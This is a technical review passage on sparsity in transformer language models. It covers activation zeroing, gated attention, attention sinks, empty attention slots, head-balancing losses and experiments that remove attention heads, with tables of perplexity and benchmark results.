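### Dropping half of the activations

Ge's paper directly measures, in finer steps, how much zeroing harms text prediction. Its test model has 1.03 billion parameters and ten layers. The first layer has an ordinary SwiGLU network, and each of the other nine has 68 routed experts and one shared expert. Three routed experts and the shared one run for each token. In the version with only SwiGLU units, every expert has 576 of them.

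Ge trained this version on about 12.4 billion tokens of educational web text. Then, without further training, Ge ran it on 5.4 million held-out tokens, keeping only the largest products for each token and expert and setting the others to zero.

| Products set to zero | Perplexity | Rise in log-perplexity (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.97 | 0 |
| 20% | 13.97 | 0.0001 |
| 40% | 13.99 | 0.0013 |
| 50% | 14.02 | 0.0036 |
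| 64.5% | 14.17 | 0.0146 |
| 70% | 14.32 | 0.0247 |
| 75% | 14.55 | 0.0410 |
| 80% | 14.96 | 0.0687 |

Dropping the smaller half of the products raised the loss by 0.0036 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 0.4 percent on average. Dropping 80 percent raised the loss 19 times as much and lowered the probability by nearly 7 percent. Dropping 70 percent raised perplexity by 2.5 percent, consistent with the increase of under 3 percent that Liu and colleagues found for most of their much larger models. Ge trained only one model of this size and kind, but the pattern is unlikely to be an accident, because the loss rises smoothly as more products are dropped and the results agree with *Prox*.

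The SwiGLU layer has a large share of nearly useless activations that a count of zeros misses. Unlike the zeros in a ReLU layer, which can all be skipped without changing the output, these activations still have a small effect. In an earlier comparison, *Efficient LLM Inference using Dynamic Input Pruning and Cache-Aware Masking* (2024) found that a Mistral model converted to ReLU could lose more than 90 percent of its activations before its performance fell as far as the SwiGLU version's did with less pruning.

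### Dispensable for one token

These experiments show that, for a given token, a model can do without many of its smallest activations. The tests mostly measure whether a model chooses the right answer, which can miss damage to its text prediction. Liu and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B kept its accuracy under zeroing, but its perplexity rose sharply. Removing whole layers from Llama-3.1-8B similarly harmed text prediction more than a knowledge score. Ge's figures are more reassuring because they come from tests of text prediction.

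Critical sparsity also doesn't measure how often each unit is needed, because the top-p rule chooses units separately for each token. With a critical sparsity of 74 percent, the largest Gemma model could be using the same quarter of its units for every token, as in arrangement B, or a different quarter for each token, as in arrangement C. An engineer could delete the units that the rule drops only in the first case.

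*Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) studied language models that run the same layers several times. When half of the neurons were kept for each token, 99.80 to 99.95 percent of the layer's neurons were kept for at least one of 16 inputs processed together. If every input kept a random half, 16 inputs would cover 99.998 percent, so these figures show only that the inputs don't share one fixed set. The accuracy results are more informative. Choosing neurons separately for each token lowered test accuracy by 0 to 2.7 points, while fixed or grouped choices, which cannot adapt to each token, lowered it by 1.8 to 20.6 points.

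While LLaDA wrote computer code, about 80 percent of its activations were dispensable at every step. But the set of units that the rule kept quickly drifted away from the set kept at the first step, and in most layers even neighbouring steps overlapped too little for the model to reuse the earlier choice.

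## What does a mean gate of 0.12 mean in an attention layer?

Qiu and colleagues report a mean gate of 0.116 for their best gated attention model, but their other measurements contradict the idea that almost nine tenths of the attention output is wasted. A low average looks easier to interpret in gated attention than in a SwiGLU layer because gated attention uses sigmoid gates.

### Where the gate sits

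For each token, an attention head computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The head compares a token's query with the keys to get attention weights, then uses those weights to average the values. An output matrix combines the results from all the heads into one vector for the residual stream. Qiu and colleagues put their gate between the weighted average and the output matrix. The gate depends on the current token, the one whose vector the layer is updating, not on the tokens it attends to.

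They compared more than 30 designs, mostly in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active per token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens and measured its perplexity on held-out English, Chinese, code, mathematics, law and literature. Without a gate, perplexity was 6.026. A gate on every dimension of every head's output lowered it to 5.761. Gates on the values also helped (5.820), but gates on the keys (6.016), on the queries (5.981) or after the output matrix (6.017) made little difference.

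The gates add weights, and a larger model usually predicts better, so the researchers also enlarged the ungated model in other ways. Adding 16 heads added 201 million weights, as many as the gates do, and gave a perplexity of 5.953. Four more experts added 400 million weights and gave 5.964. A version with a single gate per head added only 1.6 million weights and reached a lower perplexity, 5.792, so the benefit of gating doesn't come from size.

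Gates helped less in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters, where the researchers shrank the feed-forward layers to keep the total size equal. After 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with gates and 6.180 without. Gates also made training more stable. In a 48-layer version, training failed at a high learning rate without gates. The gated model trained well at that rate and did slightly better than it did at the lower rate.

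### Lower averages mostly go with better models

The next table lists the versions for which Qiu and colleagues report a mean gate value, from lowest to highest. The last column is the share of attention that goes to the first token.

| Gate | Mean gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per dimension of each head's output | 0.116 | 5.761 | 4.8% |
| One per head | 0.172 | 5.792 | 7.3% |
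| On the values | 0.221 | 5.820 | 29.7% |
| One per dimension, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 5.801 | 30.1% |
| One per dimension, the same for every token | 0.335 | 5.917 | 36.4% |
| One per dimension, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 5.900 | 45.1% |
| No gate | – | 6.026 | 46.7% |

If a missing gate counts as a gate of 1, the model with the lower mean gate also has the lower perplexity in 19 of the 21 possible pairs of these seven models. In the other two pairs, the shared gate beats the gate on the values, and the gate with a floor of 0.5 beats the one that is the same for every token. Both differences are about 0.3 percent. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

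The models in the table with the lowest mean gate values also make the best predictions, which suggests that a low mean is not a sign of idle capacity. But the designs differ in several ways at once, including where the gate sits, how many gates there are and what the gates respond to, so the table doesn't show that a lower mean causes better predictions.

The cleanest comparison comes from Qiu and colleagues, who replaced the sigmoid σ(x) with 0.5 + 0.5 · σ(x) and changed nothing else, so every gate still responded to the token but none could close more than halfway. About half of the improvement from gating disappeared. On a set of school mathematics problems, this model scored 52.75 percent, compared with 52.92 for the ungated model and 55.27 for the model with ordinary gates. Being able to close therefore helps, although the floor also halves the range over which a gate can vary. Even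 with the floor, the underlying sigmoid averaged only about 0.31, so training still pushed most gates towards the lower end of their range.

The gate that is the same for every token has learned values that stay fixed after training, so an ungated model could compute exactly the same function, as with arrangements A and B in the earlier example. Yet this gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.917. Qiu and colleagues suggest that it adds non-linearity, but multiplying by a constant is a linear operation. The gain more likely comes from rescaled weights training differently, or from chance. The gate's mean of 0.335 does not indicate how much of the layer is in use.

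Non-linearity better explains the results of the gates that respond to the token. In an ungated head, the value matrix and the output matrix multiply directly, so they are no more flexible than a single matrix. Any non-linear step between them prevents this. A gate after the output matrix is not between them, which fits its poor result.

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea without gates by normalising each head's output, which rescales it to a standard size. This added almost no weights and lowered perplexity to 5.847, achieving about two thirds of the improvement from the best gate. Normalisation prevents a head from reducing its contribution by shrinking its output, so much of the benefit of gated attention may not come from closing gates.

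### The output is as large as without gates

Qiu and colleagues also averaged, in every layer, the absolute values of the head outputs, which the gates multiply. The average was 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it. In the model without gates, it was also close to 0.05.

The gated layers therefore pass on about as much as ordinary attention layers do. The signal before the gate is about 14 times as large as the output of an ungated head, and the gates bring it back down, so an average gate of 0.116 is not a sign that the layer is idle. This comparison doesn't cover what the layer adds to the residual stream, since the output matrix can enlarge or shrink what the heads pass on.

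The three averages don't quite fit together. If every output shrank by the average factor, the result would be 0.71 × 0.116 = 0.08, not 0.05. In general,

mean(g · |y|) = mean(g) · mean(|y|) + covariance(g, |y|)

where y is a head output before the gate and g is its gate. To get from 0.08 to 0.05, the covariance has to be about −0.03, so the gates must tend to be smaller where the outputs are larger. Two outputs of 1.22 and 0.20 average 0.71, for example, and gates of 0.05 and 0.18 average 0.115. The products are 0.061 and 0.036, which average 0.05.

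The negative covariance could arise because layers with larger outputs have lower gates throughout, or because the gates within a layer close more on dimensions with large values. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related gate, placed after the normalisation steps of a transformer, tended to be smaller on dimensions with large values. It doesn't report whether attention gates do the same. The output sizes and the average of 0.116 may also come from different models, which could explain the mismatch.

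Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the gates do more than turn everything down. They counted the outputs below 0.01 and below 0.001 before and after the gate, and the share rose sharply. Some of that increase is automatic, because multiplying by a small number pushes more values under any threshold. A uniform gate of 0.116 would push every output below 0.086 under 0.01. As a control, the researchers therefore multiplied the outputs by the average gate instead of the real gates. This produced fewer near-zero values, so the real gates remove some outputs almost completely and let others through.

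The control rules out arrangement A from the earlier example, in which every gate sits at the average. It doesn't rule out B, in which the same few gates are always open, because a fixed set of closed gates would also produce many near-zero values. The evidence against B comes from the table. Gates that are the same for every token could have reproduced any fixed pattern, but the model with such gates had a perplexity of 5.917, much worse than the 5.761 of the model whose gates respond to the token.

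### Why a head cannot output nothing

An ungated head has outputs of about the same size as a gated head's, although it has no built-in way to scale them down. Its outputs are reduced instead through an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention and contributes almost nothing to the output.

The need for a workaround comes from the softmax, the formula that turns the matches between queries and keys into weights. If sᵢⱼ is the score for token i attending to token j, the weight is

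aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The attention weights are always positive, add up to 1, and depend only on the differences between scores. A head with four tokens to attend to gives each a weight of 0.25 whether all the scores are 5 or all are −5. So a head that looks for the subject of a verb has to output a weighted average of token values even when the current token is a comma and no subject is needed.

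A head without a gate can still learn to output almost nothing. Suppose the first of the four tokens has a score of 4 and the others have 0. The first token then gets 95 percent of the attention and the other three share 5 percent. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is close to zero too, as if the head had averaged the other three value vectors and applied a gate of 0.05. The first token works well for this because every later token can attend to it.

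In the ungated model of Qiu and colleagues, 46.7 percent of all attention went to the first token, averaged over the layers, compared with 4.8 percent in the model with a gate on every dimension. In layer 21, the share fell from 83 percent to 4 percent. The first-token share in the table also rises with the mean gate value at every step, while the trend in perplexity has two exceptions. This suggests that gates with low averages serve a purpose that the attention sink serves in an ordinary model. Qiu and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the similar output sizes.

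The 2026 paper by Qiu and colleagues gives more direct evidence that sinks serve a necessary function. The first token of a text often has a few extremely large entries in its vector, which help make it a sink. Qiu and colleagues capped all such entries while training a 2-billion-parameter model. Without attention gates, training failed with a cap of 100. With gates, the model trained even with a cap of 10, and its final loss was only 0.003 higher than that of the gated model without a cap. The gated model didn't need the extreme values because the gates gave it another way to scale its attention output.

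Attention sinks don't depend on extreme activations. Gating the values lowered the average of the largest activations from 1,053 to 125, but 29.7 percent of attention still went to the first token.

Removing the sink also helped a model handle texts longer than those it had trained on. Qiu and colleagues trained gated and ungated models of 1.7 billion parameters on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. On a test of long-text skills at that length, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated one 79.5. The researchers then extended both models to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how the models encode position, with no further training. At 128,000 tokens the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The ungated model's score at 32,000 tokens also fell by more than half. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the adjustment disturbs the balance of attention scores on which a sink relies, while gates are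 unaffected, but they have no theory to support this.

### Only gates that respond to the context remove sinks

If a sink is a substitute for a gate, a gate should make it unnecessary, but only if the gate can do what the sink does. A sink can take nearly all of a head's attention for one token and little for the next. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of gate can replace a sink. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing only the gate. Their sink ratio measures how common sinks are, not the share of attention shown in the previous table.

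| What the gate depends on | Gates per token | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| The token's current vector | one per dimension | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| The token's current vector | one per head | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| The token's current vector | one | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| Only which token it is | – | 31.1% | 10.0 |
| Only the token's position | – | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | one per dimension | 42.2% | 10.1 |
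| Nothing (fixed after training) | one per head | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | one | 44.3% | 10.2 |

Sinks almost disappeared when each head had its own gate and the gate depended on the token's current vector, which carries information about the preceding text. A single gate for the whole layer isn't enough, because one head may have something to contribute when another doesn't. A gate that depends only on the token's identity isn't enough either, because whether a head has found anything relevant depends on the other words. Sun and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned form of gating that depends on the input.

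Their results agree with those of Qiu and colleagues, whose fixed gates left 36.4 percent of attention on the first token. They also show that perplexity stayed between 10.0 and 10.2 whether or not the model had sinks, so sinks work about as well as gates in these models. The large improvement in the 15-billion-parameter models may be specific to those models or their training.

Another experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests that not every ungated head may need a sink. They trained an ungated model, counting prediction errors only from the 1,024th token of each text onwards. The sink ratio fell to 13.0 percent, with no change in perplexity. They argue that sinks mostly serve heads that attend to nearby words, which ignore distant text by putting their spare attention on the first token. A head may therefore need to output almost nothing less often than the softmax argument suggests, or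 it may have another way to do so.

### Sinks that carry information

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing. In the other, which the paper calls a broadcast, the value vector has a normal size and nearly every part of the image attends to the sink, so the head adds roughly the same vector everywhere.

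To check that the two kinds of sink work differently, they set the sinks' values to zero in trained networks. This made little difference for sinks with small values but substantially changed the network's final output for broadcasting sinks. The two kinds can't be distinguished by attention weights alone.

They then trained an image model with the gate of Qiu and colleagues. Sinks that do nothing fell from 0.25 per image to 0.00, as expected, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A model with gates may therefore have more sinks than one without, as long as the sinks carry information. It is unclear whether this happens in language models. The 4.8 percent figure covers only the first token, so it would miss a broadcast from a later token.

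### Abstention and noise filtering

A head abstains when it outputs almost nothing because it has found nothing relevant. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, argues that softmax attention can't do this, and that it also can't filter noise, which means weakening a value because of what it contains. The head's output is a weighted average of values, and each value vector carries traces of many features, most of which are irrelevant to that head. Averaging passes these traces on along with the useful part.

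A gate on the head's output can shut the head off for a particular token, but it acts after the values have been averaged, so it can't weaken one value and leave another alone. Gating each value before the average makes that possible, but those gates don't depend on the current token, so they can't close just because that token needs nothing from the head. This fits the table from Qiu and colleagues, in which gating the values left most of the attention sink in place.

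Wang measured the two abilities separately by giving each its own mechanism. For abstention, each head gets an extra slot that it can attend to, with a learned score b and a value fixed at zero:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

Attention to the slot adds nothing to the output, so the weights on real tokens no longer have to add up to 1. For filtering, a sigmoid gate multiplies each value vector. One version computes the gate from the vector's length, and another from a learned weighted sum of its entries. Wang trained models of four sizes on web text, three times each from different random starting weights. The table gives the reduction in loss, in nats, for the version with the learned weighted sum.

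| Model size (parameters) | Abstention alone | Filtering, added to abstention | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0036 | 0.0221 |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0065 | 0.0133 |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0054 | 0.0106 |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0089 | 0.0193 |

At 10 million parameters, abstention provided five sixths of the benefit. From 50 million upwards, filtering provided about half. The figure for abstention at 350 million is unreliable because the three runs gave 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026. The gain from adding filtering was steadier and positive in all three runs.

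Wang uses this to explain why earlier studies of gated attention disagreed about the reason it works. Researchers studying small models would mostly find abstention, while those studying larger ones would find a mixture of abstention and filtering. This is plausible for gates on the values, which do both, but less convincing for the gate on the output, which can't filter individual values. It also doesn't explain why normalising the head outputs gave Qiu and colleagues two thirds of their improvement, since normalisation can neither silence a head nor pick out single values. Wang's largest model is also far smaller than theirs, so the even split may not hold at 15 billion parameters.

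The empty slot took 12 percent of attention at 10 million parameters and 54 percent at 350 million. Yet it helped less at 124 million than at 10 million, apparently because larger models get better at imitating abstention without it. In the 124-million-parameter model without the slot, the first token took 6.0 percent of attention and its value vector was 0.42 times the usual length. With the slot, the share fell to 0.5 percent and the length returned to normal. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters and a similar slot in every head, puts 34 to 48 percent of its attention there, depending on the type of layer.

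A head in such a model may put half of its attention weight on positions that add little or nothing to its output. That share is as poor a measure of wasted capacity as a low gate average. The weights must sum to one, and the model predicts better when a head can put some of that weight where it has little or no effect.

In one control experiment, Wang applied the length-based gate to the attention weights instead of the values, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. Closing a gate could then only move attention to other tokens. Training left these gates almost fully open, with averages between 0.987 and 0.999, but they brought no clear benefit. The same gates on the values reduced the loss by 0.004 to 0.007.

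To find out how each mechanism protects a model, Wang disturbed the values in the trained 124-million-parameter models. In each head, Wang added a piece of a value from an unrelated text to each of the shortest 25% of value vectors. With pieces 0.4 times the typical length, the loss rose by 0.110 in the ordinary model, 0.021 in the model with only the empty slot, 0.042 in the model with only the length-based gate, and 0.029 in the model with only the gate that uses a learned weighted sum.

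The models got this protection in different ways. The one with the empty slot mostly avoided the disturbed values, putting only 20 percent of its attention on them, compared with 36 percent in the ordinary model. The one with the length-based gate put 44 percent of its attention on them but was still harmed less than the ordinary model, because the gate weakened what the head read. That gate failed when the added pieces were twice as large, because they made the short vectors long enough to pass. The loss then rose by 4.40, compared with 2.63 in the ordinary model.

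### A different account of how gates remove sinks

Wang gives essentially the same explanation as Sun and colleagues for why sinks disappear, which is that a model with a gate no longer needs them. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, look instead at how the gate affects the sink's traces in the output and in the learning signal. They object that Qiu and colleagues, who say that sparse gates filter out irrelevant context, leave open how a gate could act on the sink in particular rather than shrink everything.

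The analysis starts from the table of head outputs, with one row per token and one column per dimension. If many tokens attend mainly to the same sink, their outputs share a component, which appears in the table as a pattern that stands out from the rest. Its strength in each row depends on how much that token attends to the sink. Random matrix theory gives a limit on how strong a pattern can get by chance, so the analysis treats patterns above that limit as real structure.

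Kim and colleagues measured a gated model with about a billion parameters before and after the gate, using 16 pieces of text. The gate reduced the share of variation above the limit and raised the effective rank, so the output was less dominated by a few patterns. The strongest pattern also became less similar to the pattern of attention to the sinks.

They then rescaled every dimension to the same spread, to remove the effect of simple shrinking, and compared the patterns most similar to the sinks with those least similar. The gate kept 74.0 percent of the strength of the most similar patterns and 94.5 percent for the least similar. When they replaced each token's gate values with their average, the figures were 95.7 and 99.0 percent. The selective effect therefore depends on gates that differ between dimensions.

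But without the rescaling, the gate kept 4.7 percent of the strength of the sink-like patterns and 4.4 percent of the others, so it didn't weaken the sinks more than anything else. Qiu and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, removed nearly all sinks with a single gate per head. Such a gate can't treat a head's dimensions differently, so removing sinks doesn't require selective weakening inside a head, though such weakening may happen.

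The account also covers training. The learning signal for a token's value vector is a sum over all the later tokens that attend to it, so a sink receives a very large signal. In a model with 410 million parameters and no gates, the signal for the first token's value was 25.4 times the average for other tokens. With gates it was 5.7 times, because the gate multiplies every term in the sum by a number below 1. Kim and colleagues confirmed this in a trained gated model, where leaving the gate out of the calculation made the first token's signal much larger. They link such large signals to the extreme activations that accompany sinks.

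Fixed gates only partly test Kim and colleagues' account. A fixed gate below 1 also weakens the learning signal, but equally for every token, so the first token keeps its lead. Sinks remained with fixed gates in both sets of experiments, as that account predicts, but the simpler explanation predicts the same. To separate the two, one could train a model in which the gate weakens the learning signal but leaves the output unchanged. If sinks still formed, the weakened signal would be a side effect.

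Results with Wang's empty slot favour the simpler explanation. The slot reduced the first token's share of attention by more than 90% without a gate on the output. It has little in common with a sigmoid gate except that both let a head output almost nothing.

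## Do attention heads with low average gates waste capacity?

Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that these heads waste capacity, in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*. They argue that in current language models a fixed subset of attention heads stays active while the rest are nearly inactive, a pattern they call head collapse. They compare heads to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which can also come to use only a few of its experts. Their argument also covers heads without gates, because they treat the attention sink as a gate.

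### The hidden gate in an ordinary head

An ungated head outputs a weighted average of value vectors. If token 0 is the sink, the output for token t is

output = a₀v₀ + a₁v₁ + … + aₜvₜ

If the sink's value vector v₀ is close to zero, the first term disappears. The other weights add up to 1 − a₀, so dividing each of them by 1 − a₀ gives new weights ãⱼ that add up to 1:

output ≈ (1 − a₀) · (ã₁v₁ + … + ãₜvₜ), with ãⱼ = aⱼ / (1 − a₀)

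The sum in brackets is what the head would output if it put no attention on the sink. The factor 1 − a₀ scales that sum, lies between 0 and 1 and changes from token to token, so it works as a gate.

Suppose a head gives 0.80 of its attention to the sink, 0.15 to a second token and 0.05 to a third, and the tokens' values are the single numbers 0, 10 and 2. The output is 0 + 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. Without the sink, the other two weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the output would be 7.5 + 0.5 = 8. The hidden gate is 0.2, the share of attention that doesn't go to the sink, and multiplying it by 8 gives the head's actual output of 1.6.

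The hidden gate is also a sigmoid. If sⱼ is the score of token j before the softmax, then

1 − a₀ = σ(log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₜ)) − s₀)

The gate closes when the sink's score exceeds the combined score of the other tokens. Models such as gpt-oss-20b have an empty slot instead of a sink, and the formula is exact for them because the slot's value is zero by design.

In ordinary models, the formula that treats attention to the first token as a closed gate is an approximation. Fu and colleagues checked it by setting the first token's value to zero in two Qwen3 models. Doing this only in heads that gave the first token more than 75 percent of their attention barely changed the average score on nine tests. Doing it in every head lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's average by one point, but the 8-billion-parameter model's average fell from 70.4 to 64.1, and its score on the general knowledge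 test MMLU fell from 75.4 to 50.3. They call the loss negligible, which is true only of the larger model. In heads with weaker sinks, the first token can carry information, and the formula then counts useful attention as a closed gate.

### How uneven the heads are

Fu and colleagues define a head's importance score as its mean gate over all tokens in a batch, using the explicit gate where the model has one and the hidden gate otherwise. They measure imbalance with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a layer's scores divided by their mean, averaged over all layers. For a layer of four heads with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.35 and the coefficient is 1.15. If all four heads score 0.3, the mean is the same but the coefficient is 0.

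They plotted the scores of every head in Llama-3.1-8B (which has ordinary attention), gpt-oss-20b (which has the empty slot) and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B (which has explicit gates). In all three, some heads had high scores and many had very low ones. They then ran more Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss models on 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and found the same pattern, with more imbalance in larger models.

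Imbalance also grew while Fu and colleagues trained their own models, then levelled off. It rose sharply near the start in models with explicit gates and gradually in the others. They suggest that a head can become idle only once it has a working gate, which an ordinary head must first develop from an attention sink. Their best evidence for a fixed subset of heads comes from a 2-billion-parameter model, where largely the same heads had high scores on different datasets.

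This score is more informative than a mean over a whole layer because it shows whether the same heads are open every time. But it is still a mean gate value, so it can't distinguish a head that is always slightly open from one that is sometimes fully open, and it doesn't measure the size of the signal. Calling the score "importance" assumes a result that would have to be shown by a removal experiment.

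### Training heads towards equal use

To reduce the imbalance, Fu and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

extra loss = λ · Σ (number of heads in the layer) · (coefficient of variation in the layer)²

The sum runs over all layers, and λ sets the strength of the term. With their λ of 0.0001, the uneven four-head layer above adds about 0.0005 to the loss. The penalty is zero whenever all heads in a layer have the same score, whether that score is high or low.

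They trained models of three sizes on educational web text, with and without the extra loss. The table gives the average score on ten tests, in percent, and the prediction error on held-out text, in bits per byte.

| Model | Attention | Score | Score, balanced | Error | Error, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | ordinary | 39.54 | 40.82 | 0.8152 | 0.8123 |
| 0.6B | empty slot | 40.31 | 41.11 | 0.8123 | 0.8116 |
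| 0.6B | gated | 40.43 | 41.35 | 0.8176 | 0.8121 |
| 1B | ordinary | 42.59 | 43.35 | 0.7591 | 0.7562 |
| 1B | empty slot | 43.27 | 43.75 | 0.7583 | 0.7567 |
| 1B | gated | 42.69 | 43.98 | 0.7572 | 0.7547 |
| 2B | ordinary | 45.46 | 46.83 | 0.7243 | 0.7198 |
| 2B | empty slot | 46.35 | 46.50 | 0.7226 | 0.7202 |
| 2B | gated | 46.30 | 47.70 | 0.7232 | 0.7197 |

Balancing improved both measures in all nine comparisons. Each figure appears to come from one training run, so any single gain could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain all nine.

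The gains from balancing are small for models in which most heads supposedly do little. For the 0.6B and 1B models, balancing achieved 1 to 9 percent of the reduction in prediction error that came from moving to the next size up. On test scores, it achieved 16 to 42 percent of the larger model's gain, though these scores are noisier. The comparison is rough because the larger models also trained on more text. If balancing did put idle heads to work, they improved text prediction much less than extra parameters and data would have.

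Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned three existing models on long reasoning texts. Balancing raised the average score on six reasoning tests from 74.7 to 75.2 in Qwen3-4B, from 74.3 to 76.0 in Qwen3-8B and from 56.5 to 59.0 in Llama-3.1-8B. On six tests with long documents, the average rose more, by 1.3, 4.7 and 3.5 points respectively. Scores rose in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and test.

Fine-tuning needed a modified loss. With the original loss, the heads that were already busy kept their high gates, and the gates of the others rose to match until nearly every head in Qwen3-8B had a high score. Fu and colleagues say that this satisfied the loss without balancing use, so they exempted the busiest heads in each layer and balanced only the rest. This also shows a weakness of the importance score, since a head's score can rise without the head becoming more useful.

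The gains from balancing are evidence that training can make better use of the heads. They don't show that each head with a low average gate was useless before, because a head that does a rare job well might be able to learn a second one. The experiments also don't separate the effect of balancing from the effect of adding any mild constraint to the gates.

Research on mixture-of-experts models suggests that equal use isn't a goal in itself. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that balancing the experts within small batches of text gave worse models than balancing them across the much larger global batch. A small batch may contain mostly one kind of text, such as computer code, and balancing within it forces code through every expert. Balancing over the global batch lets experts specialise, as long as each is used enough overall. Something similar may explain the gains from balancing heads.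 In the balanced 2-billion-parameter model of Fu and colleagues, which heads were busy varied more from dataset to dataset.

### Removing the quiet heads

Fu and colleagues also cite two head-removal studies, but draw a stronger conclusion than the studies support. They say that a model can lose over 25 percent of its heads and keep its accuracy, because these heads "contribute minimally to any task".

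In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues tested 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They scored every head with twelve measures of inactivity, then set the outputs of the least active heads to zero to find the largest share they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1 percent of the original. That share averaged 12 percent on MMLU, 14 percent on WinoGrande and 21 percent on PIQA. It exceeded 25 percent for five of the 14 models on PIQA and for none on the other two tests. If anything, these averages are too high, because they use the measure that worked best for each model on each test.

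Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also chose the heads separately for each input. As with critical sparsity, the result doesn't show that the same heads are dispensable for every input.

One of the twelve measures is the average attention on the first token. For a head without an explicit gate, this equals 1 minus the importance score, so the study also tests that score. On MMLU, choosing heads by this measure allowed only 4.6 percent of heads to be removed on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the figure was 1.0 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for the best alternative. The most reliable measure overall was the average size of a head's output relative to the other heads in its layer, which the importance score leaves out.

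The first-token measure can fail because some models use other tokens as sinks. Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token, and the OLMo-2 models use two sink tokens, so a closed head can appear open. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that several tokens may act as sinks.

The measure also depends heavily on the text. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the heads with the most attention on the first token were mostly in later layers for MMLU questions, but many were in early layers for PIQA questions. Importance scores from one dataset therefore may not describe how the model uses its heads on another.

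Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the same heads for every input, which comes closer to testing the claim that a fixed subset of heads is idle. They ranked heads by their attention to the first token on MMLU questions and deleted those with the most, which are the heads with the lowest hidden gates. The table shows the results of deleting 12.5 percent of the heads without retraining. The multiple-choice column averages eight tests, and HumanEval tests code writing.

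| Model | Multiple choice: before → after | GSM8K: before → after | HumanEval: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 |

Qwen3-4B lost 0.6 points on multiple-choice questions but 54 on school mathematics. Testing it only on multiple choice would have made an eighth of its heads appear spare.

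Part of the difference may come from the format. A multiple-choice question needs one prediction, whereas a worked solution needs hundreds, and one early mistake can spoil the rest. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-4B lost a third of its mathematics score and almost none of its coding score, and both tasks require long answers. Sok and colleagues used MMLU to choose which heads to delete, so some of those heads may have been open on mathematics problems. If so, a low gate on one kind of text doesn't reliably show that the model can do without the head on another.

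Deleting 25 percent of the heads lowered even the average multiple-choice score, by 2.2 to 4.7 points in four models. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 65.3 to 52.4 percent on MMLU, and its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

The hidden gate is still a useful signal. Choosing which heads to remove by the size of their weights, a common alternative, left Qwen3-4B with a GSM8K score of 1.7 percent, and a method that also considers the size of a head's inputs left it with 18.8 percent. Removing the heads with the strongest sinks one at a time also had almost no effect on MMLU. Heads with low gates are on average less needed than others, but a model can't necessarily lose many of them at once.

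### Heads that open for one kind of text

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a clearly specialized head in Llama-2-7B. Head 25 of layer 16 attends mainly to the sink on Wikipedia articles, but to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code and hardly affected its predictions for Wikipedia. On Wikipedia alone, this head would have a very low importance score, and removing it would seem harmless. Guo and colleagues report that many other heads change with context in the same way, although their triggers are harder to describe.

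They also built a small task that shows why a head might stay closed most of the time. The model reads strings made from 64 characters. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, but after the triggers "t", "e" and space, the model must repeat the character before the trigger. A one-layer transformer with one head learned to attend to the preceding character after these three triggers and to the sink after the other 61 characters. Without the head, the model copied worse than random guessing but did everything else as well as before. Keeping this head open more often would not help, because its information is useful only after a trigger.

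For a closely related task, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a model with ordinary attention must have a sink at some position without a trigger. Closed heads can therefore be part of a correct solution. But the theorem doesn't establish how many heads need a sink, and in a trained model with four layers of four heads, at least one head had none. The theorem can't show that every head with a low average gate in a large language model is useful.

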